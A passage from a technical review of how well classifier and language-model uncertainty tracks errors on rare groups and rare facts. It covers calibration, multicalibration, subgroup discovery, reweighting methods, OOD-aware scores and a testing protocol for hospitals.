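The models tended to fail on rarer facts, but their wrong answers still had high confidence. With the other measures held fixed, confidence correlated only weakly with the subject's popularity (0.04 to 0.15 on films and songs). It correlated more strongly with how often the subject appeared together with the answer the model gave (0.17 to 0.61).

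This relationship also held for most of the models' wrong answers about films and songs, with a correlation of 0.66 for GPT-3.5's wrong answers about songs. Between 40% and 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular names than the right ones. A model that does not know who directed a film may therefore name a better-known director, or the film's producer, and be more confident because that name is familiar in this context. Larger models in the same family showed the same pattern.

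Confidence still helped rank right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.839 on data that Ni and colleagues balanced where accuracy was very high or low. Recalibration corrected most of the overconfidence but left the ranking almost unchanged. A small network that received both the confidence and the document count for the model's answer reached an AUROC of 0.877. This network is a loss predictor that takes a measure of rarity as an input, much like the version of DEUP that uses density. On a type of question the network had not been trained on, the improvement was smaller, from 0.828 to 0.845.

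Ni and colleagues had no access to the models' training text, so they could only estimate from Wikipedia how often each model saw a fact. The results are also correlations, and popularity may be correlated with other things that make a question easy.

Models also favor well-known names in multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) sorted answers into three groups by the popularity of the option the model chose. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 across the groups, but accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular options to 3% for the most popular. When the correct answer was "None of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. Because the groups depend on the chosen answer, these figures do not measure accuracy on rare facts.

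*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at questions about obscure subjects that models answered wrongly with a probability of at least 95%. Among all possible tokens ranked by probability, the right answer had a median rank of 16 in one model and 42 in another, so it was usually not a close competitor. Because the test included only confident errors, it can't show how common they are, but it confirms that a model can lack a rare fact almost entirely and still give a wrong answer high probability.

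### Questions with several right answers

A model may also look uncertain because more than one answer could count as right. For example, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to an anagram or to dyslexia, and a model might give each answer half the time. This uncertainty is aleatoric, whereas uncertainty about a missing birthday is epistemic.

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) report that Tomov and colleagues (2025) proved that uncertainty scores based on the consistency of repeated answers, or on an ensemble, are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. On datasets of ambiguous questions, the scores performed close to chance.

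Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to improve error prediction by taking ambiguity into account. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then combined them as

predicted error score = (1 − a) × (score for clear questions) + a × (score for ambiguous questions),

where a is either a label of 0 or 1 or a separate model's estimate of the probability that the question is ambiguous.

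The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, where many questions are ambiguous, and TriviaQA, where fewer are. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. The mutual information score measures how much the model's answers depend on earlier answers included in the prompt. The numbers show how well each score works for deciding when to abstain, where 0 matches random abstention and 1 matches a perfect ranking of errors.

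| Score and dataset | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Mutual information, AmbigQA | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Mutual information, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores tested, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six scores tested, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

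Ambiguity information helped in most cases, but the largest gains probably have another cause. On TriviaQA, ambiguity labels did not improve the result for mutual information, while ambiguity estimates nearly tripled it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more informative than a yes-or-no label, and that the TriviaQA labels may be unreliable because a language model produced them. But the model that estimates ambiguity uses uncertainty scores as inputs, so its estimates could also carry information about errors. That would explain why the gains almost disappear when the error predictor already has all six scores.

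The uncertainty about ambiguous questions was also partly justified. Qwen3-14B answered 50% of them correctly on AmbigQA, compared with 55% of the clear ones, even though the grading accepted any valid answer.

These tests did not sort questions by rarity, but ambiguity could easily make it hard to tell when a model is uncertain because a fact is rare. A model might split its answers evenly between two valid readings of a question about a famous person, and between two wrong dates for an obscure one. A score based only on that split would be the same for both questions, although the expected error is near 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

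### When the grading is wrong

All of these comparisons depend on a person or program judging which answers are right. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the way grading mistakes distort AUROC depends on their cause. Mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty score add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5, but do not systematically favour any score. If the same factor influences both the mistakes and the score, AUROC can make a bad score look good or a good score look bad.

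Length is one such factor. Suppose the right answer is "Paris", and a model replies "She was born in the city of Paris, which is in France." If each of the 12 words has a probability of 0.95, the whole reply has a probability of only 0.54, so a score based on that probability rates it as much less certain than a one-word answer. A common grading method measures the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer, which is about 0.15 here. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the method marks the reply as wrong. The evaluation then credits the uncertainty score with detecting an error, even though the model answered correctly.

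Santilli and colleagues compared seven grading methods on four models and four datasets, and found that the choice of method changed which uncertainty scores ranked best. Answer length was a competitive uncertainty score under grading based on word overlap, but ranked last when a language model did the grading. On 450 answers that people also graded, the overlap method with a threshold of 0.5 agreed with them no better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement). The language model's kappa was 0.80 to 0.85, about the same as people's agreement with each other.

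Rarity could cause the same problem, although Santilli and colleagues did not test it. A grader might accept an alternative name for a famous place but mark a correct alternative name for an obscure place wrong. If the model being tested is also less certain about obscure places, its uncertainty will seem to track errors on rare facts better than it really does. A fair test would need people to check a sample of the grades for rare facts and another for common facts.

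## What makes uncertainty follow error in rare groups?

If a classifier is too confident about a rare group, it needs to rank its predictions for that group below predictions that are more likely to be right. Lowering its confidence everywhere won't help much. Remedies differ in whether they can change the ranking and in what a developer has to know about the group beforehand.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

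Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier is from a perfect ranking, which would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a classifier with overall accuracy a had such a ranking and answered only a share c of its inputs (its coverage), its accuracy on those inputs would be 1 when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. The selective-classification gap at coverage c is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the classifier's actual accuracy on the inputs it answers.

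Suppose the invented X-ray classifier must answer 9,600 of its 10,000 scans and defer the other 400. With a perfect ranking, the answered scans would include all 9,456 that it gets right, for an accuracy of 98.5%. But the classifier has the same confidence in every scan, so the scans it defers can only be picked at random, and its accuracy stays at 94.56%, which is 3.94 percentage points lower. Ranking the scans by group and deferring the 400 rare ones would raise accuracy to 96%, closing 1.44 points of that gap.

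Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources.

| Source of the gap | What could reduce it |
|---|---|
| Noise or ambiguity in the labels | Repeated or more careful labelling |
| Errors that the best possible classifier would not make | A more capable model |
| Predictions in the wrong order | A score that uses more information about each input |
| Chance variation in a finite sample | More labelled cases for validation |
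| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Better training, or adaptation to the new data |

(The paper's formula for the second source gives a high value even to a certain and correct answer of "no disease". The argument needs the excess risk instead.)

Recalibration can help only if it changes how predictions are ranked by confidence, and the usual methods hardly change that ranking. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, using a curve that never decreases. Apart from ties, the ranking stays the same, so the classifier answers the same inputs at any given coverage and the gap does not change.

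Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T, can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image's top logit is 1 higher than the second-highest and the rest are negligible, while another image's top logit is 3 higher than nine equal logits. Their confidences are 73% and 69%, but with T = 0.5 they become 88% and 98%. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, however, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, but took five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. These results are averages over whole test sets, so they do not show whether ensembles also help with rare groups.

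### Recalibrating known groups

A separate calibration curve for each group can change how predictions from different groups rank against each other. If a hospital lowers the classifier's confidence to 60% on the rare scans and raises it to 96% on the others, all the rare scans rank below the others. If the penalty for a deferral is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the total penalty falls from 544 to 424. The hospital could get the same result with separate thresholds, such as 99% for rare scans and 90% for common ones. But it would have to reset these thresholds whenever the penalty for deferral changed, whereas the calibrated confidences would still be valid.

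Neither method finds the errors within a group if confidence is misleading there. In the earlier example, accuracy was 40% on the more confident half of the rare scans and 80% on the other half. A curve that never falls can't follow this drop, so the best it can do is assign 60% to all the rare scans.

Both methods also require knowing an input's group before the answer is known. In the invented example, only the diagnosis identifies the rare scans, so a hospital would need a substitute, such as the patient's history or the type of scanner.

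A patient can belong to several groups at once, and correcting the confidence for one group can upset it for another. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' multicalibration algorithm therefore makes many small corrections. Each step works on held-out cases with known outcomes:

1. Divide the predictions into levels, such as ten equal bins between 0 and 1.
2. Pick a group and a level, and compute Δ, the average outcome minus the average prediction for the group's members at that level.
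3. If Δ is larger than α in either direction, add it to all of those predictions.

The algorithm repeats this until no group has a discrepancy larger than α at any level. For the rare X-rays, Δ is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35, so one step lowers their confidence to 60%. This step also reduces the average squared loss by 0.04 × 0.35², or 0.0049. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such post-processing only lowers squared loss, but makes the predictor more complex.

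*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) writes such corrections as a constant for each level plus a constant for each group at that level. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) considers the method hard to use partly because it repeatedly rounds predictions into levels. The developer must also save the list of corrections and apply it to every new input, a detail that *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) found missing from the original algorithm.

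### When post-processing helps

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, all with two possible labels. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups by attributes such as age and race, and measured the calibration error in the worst group. The table shows some of their results, where lower is better.

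| Model and task | No post-processing | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, health survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, health survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Models that were already well calibrated overall, such as small neural networks on tabular data, usually had little calibration error within groups. The main exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where post-processing reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. On images and text, the original algorithm helped in five of six cases, and isotonic regression, which uses no group information, helped in four. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first.

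Multicalibration has drawbacks too. Its algorithms are sensitive to their settings, and trying all the settings took one to two hours on 100,000 held-out cases. Holding out those cases leaves fewer for training, and post-processing lowered the neural network's accuracy on the health survey from 86.4% to 83.5%. A network that has memorized its training data has few errors there to correct, and reusing that data for post-processing often made the worst group's calibration much worse.

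This study measured uncertainty within groups, unlike most work on the other remedies. But calibration error does not show whether wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones within a group. Each group also made up more than 0.5% of its dataset, and Hansen and colleagues did not choose the groups for being hard.

### Finding groups that nobody recorded

A developer who does not know the groups in advance can search for them. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They clustered 22,281 test images into 15 groups of between 223 and 4,354 images. The clustering used the classifier's predictions and features, and features from a vision-language model that had no medical training.

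The classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to about 95% across 17 groups based on recorded attributes. Some of the discovered groups matched known factors, such as pacemakers or the angle of the X-ray, while others remained unexplained. Two groups with similar recorded attributes differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier detected.

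These results provide little evidence about uncertainty, as the group with 61% accuracy shows. The classifier called nearly every image in it positive, and about 61% of them were. If its confidence there was also about 61%, its uncertainty was accurate even though many of its answers were wrong. Bissoto and colleagues report accuracy and related measures but not confidence, so it is unclear whether the two matched. Their method requires few resources if labelled test cases are available, but it will miss a hard group whose features overlap with those of easy cases.

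*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a method for hospitals that have recorded attributes for only a small set of images. CAPRA trains models to infer attributes such as age bracket and image quality from the image itself, and uses the small set to calibrate these inferences. It then gives more weight in training to the kinds of image on which the classifier does worst. Because CAPRA calibrates only its estimates of group membership, the classifier's own confidence could still be wrong.

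The researchers added CAPRA's groups to five existing training methods on photographs of retinas, images of skin lesions and chest X-rays. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was a method that retrains only a network's last layer, used on chest X-rays. It had the best worst-group accuracy on those images without CAPRA, 77.7%, and adding CAPRA lowered it to 74.5%.

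Calibrated probabilities of group membership could still help estimate uncertainty. Suppose an image has a 70% chance of belonging to a group on which the classifier is 60% accurate, and a 30% chance of belonging to one on which it is 96% accurate. If accuracy depends only on the group, the right confidence is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.96, or about 71%. The main comparison for CAPRA measures accuracy and does not test this use.

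### Training for unknown groups

A developer can also try to reduce errors on rare groups without identifying them. Training for a list of known groups is risky when the list is incomplete. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 10%, 20% and 20% on three groups of equal size. A developer who knows only about the first two groups and minimizes the higher of their error rates would prefer a model with rates of 15%, 15% and 40%, because the higher known rate falls from 20% to 15%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can leave at least one omitted group no better off, or even worse off, than under ordinary training.

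Their alternative, MARLA, starts with an ordinary classifier and a held-out set of labelled examples. If the classifier gives an example's true label a probability of p, the example gets a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), so likely mistakes count for more. MARLA finds the k directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most, and adds a correction to the logits that depends only on those directions,

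new logits = old logits + AᵀVᵀz,

where z is the vector of features, V contains the k directions, and A is the only part that MARLA trains. With ten directions and two classes, A has just 20 numbers. This limits how far the correction can adapt to individual examples.

Without any group information, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 percentage points of the best on the other two. On intensive-care records, it improved on ordinary training by 6.1 points. Gourabathina and colleagues judge it mainly by accuracy, and the weights could make its confidence less reliable. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a disease, and the classifier correctly reports a 10% risk. With γ = 2, each patient with the disease gets about five times the weight of each patient without it, so diseased patients make up 36% of the weighted data.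 A correction that fitted these data perfectly would report a 36% risk. A developer using such a method should therefore recalibrate on unweighted cases.

*UMIX* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses the history of training instead. A developer trains a network and records whether it misclassifies each training example in each epoch (pass through the data) after the first several. An example misclassified in a share u of those epochs gets a weight of 1 + ηu in a second round of training. With η = 5, an example that the network got wrong in 8 of 10 epochs gets a weight of 5, while one it always got right gets a weight of 1. In the second round, the network trains on blends of pairs of examples, with their weighted losses combined, which makes it harder for the network to memorize the exceptions.

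Han and colleagues report that UMIX consistently outperformed earlier methods that don't use group labels. It roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Its measure of uncertainty requires the true label, so users can't rely on it to judge how far to trust a new prediction. Han and colleagues assume that the training labels contain no noise, because mislabelled examples and minority examples are hard to tell apart. This is a strong assumption, given how common labelling mistakes are among the hardest ImageNet photographs.

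The evidence about uncertainty is better for group DRO, which requires group labels, because Jones and colleagues measured how abstention affected the worst group after training with it.

### Combining error and membership

Some scores combine confidence with a measure of how unfamiliar the input is. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) defines a task in which a share α of inputs are in-domain and the rest come from new classes (OOD). The loss is zero for accepting a right answer, β for accepting an in-domain error, and 1 − β for accepting an OOD input. To minimize the average loss on accepted inputs, a system has to separate right answers from everything else, but it need not distinguish in-domain errors from OOD inputs.

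Their score, SIRC, is

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))),

where S₁ is softmax confidence or negative entropy, S₁ᵐᵃˣ is its highest possible value, and S₂ is a score that tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. One choice for S₂ is the negative of the residual, the part of an input's features that lies outside the main directions of the training features. If S₂ has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ on in-domain data, Xia and Bouganis set a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ.

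For an input with 90% confidence and an average S₂, the score is −0.1 × (1 + e⁻³), or −0.105, so S₂ barely affects it. If S₂ is five standard deviations below its mean, the score falls to −0.84, about the same as for a familiar input with 20% confidence.

The table shows AUROCs for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Both columns measure how well each score separates the given inputs from in-domain inputs that the network classified correctly. Energy combines all the logits into one number, and ViM adds the residual to that number.

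| Score | In-domain errors | OOD inputs, average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Entropy | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | About 0.90 | 0.934 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 |

SIRC kept nearly all of entropy's ability to detect errors and was better at detecting OOD inputs. When in-domain errors accounted for most of the risk, plain confidence was still best. SIRC needs no retraining, only the mean and spread of S₂ on in-domain data.

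If the classifier is almost certain of a wrong answer, SIRC will probably accept it however unusual the input looks. This is a serious weakness for rare groups where the classifier makes confident errors. At 99.99% confidence, an S₂ five standard deviations below average lowers the score only to −0.0008, the same as for a familiar input with 99.92% confidence.

Later comparisons gave mixed results. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, SIRC did slightly better than confidence alone on CIFAR-100, but with a vision transformer on ImageNet, every version of SIRC did slightly worse. The paper's own method sets separate thresholds for confidence and familiarity. In a more realistic test, the researchers chose these thresholds using one OOD dataset and applied them to another. The method's F1 score was 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone, but the best thresholds for the new data would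 have given 31.9.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, argue against separating in-domain from OOD inputs. They rank inputs by the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c is the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w is the density of those it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a right answer are this ratio times the classifier's overall odds of being right, so inputs with a higher ratio have a lower expected error.

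One of their scores estimates the ratio by comparing an input's distances to correctly and incorrectly classified training examples. An input equally far from both gets a neutral score, however unfamiliar it is. Their methods outperformed earlier ones when the inputs' appearance changed. A likely problem for rare groups is that a network that has memorized its training set misclassifies few training examples, so there are few to measure distance from. Mistakes on held-out data would be a better reference.

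The main evaluations of SIRC and these competing methods compare in-domain inputs as a whole with OOD inputs and do not include separate results for rare in-domain groups.

### A protocol for small groups

Most of these remedies lack direct evidence about rare groups, so a hospital should test its own model, for example with the following protocol.

1. Fix the model, the uncertainty score and the threshold. Decide how bad each kind of error and a deferral are, and what counts as the right answer, such as a biopsy or the majority view of three radiologists.

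2. List the groups before looking at the results. Include recorded attributes, and add groups from a clustering method. Use one set of cases to find the clusters and a different set to measure performance on them. Keep groups that depend on the final diagnosis in a separate list, because the system cannot use them to decide when to defer.

3. Label a random sample of recent cases, then label extra cases from the small groups. Include cases that the model answered confidently, since a review of deferred cases alone would miss confident errors. If 29 randomly chosen answered cases from a group contain no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate on such cases is below about 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05.

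4. For each group, report accuracy, average confidence, coverage, the error rate on answered cases and the AUROC for failure detection, with confidence intervals. A group with too few errors for a useful AUROC should be marked as untested.

5. Compare the model's abstentions with simple alternatives in the same group. For the 400 rare X-rays in the earlier example, with a deferral a tenth as bad as an error, the comparison would be as follows.

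| Policy for the rare scans | Errors | Deferred scans | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Defer the 200 least confident | 120 | 200 | 140 |
| Defer 200 at random | 80 | 200 | 100 |
| Defer all | 0 | 400 | 40 |

Abstention reduces the penalty here, but does worse than deferring scans at random, so the confidence score is misleading within the group.

6. Ask a second expert to check the apparent confident errors without seeing the model's answer, along with a sample of the apparent right answers. Then measure the worst groups again on new cases, because some groups will have looked bad by chance.

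7. Try the cheapest suitable remedy first. If the group is identifiable before the answer, recalibrate it or defer it entirely. If it is not, collect more examples or better measurements, or retrain the model. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on cases that played no part in the repair, and again whenever the model, the equipment or the mix of patients changes.
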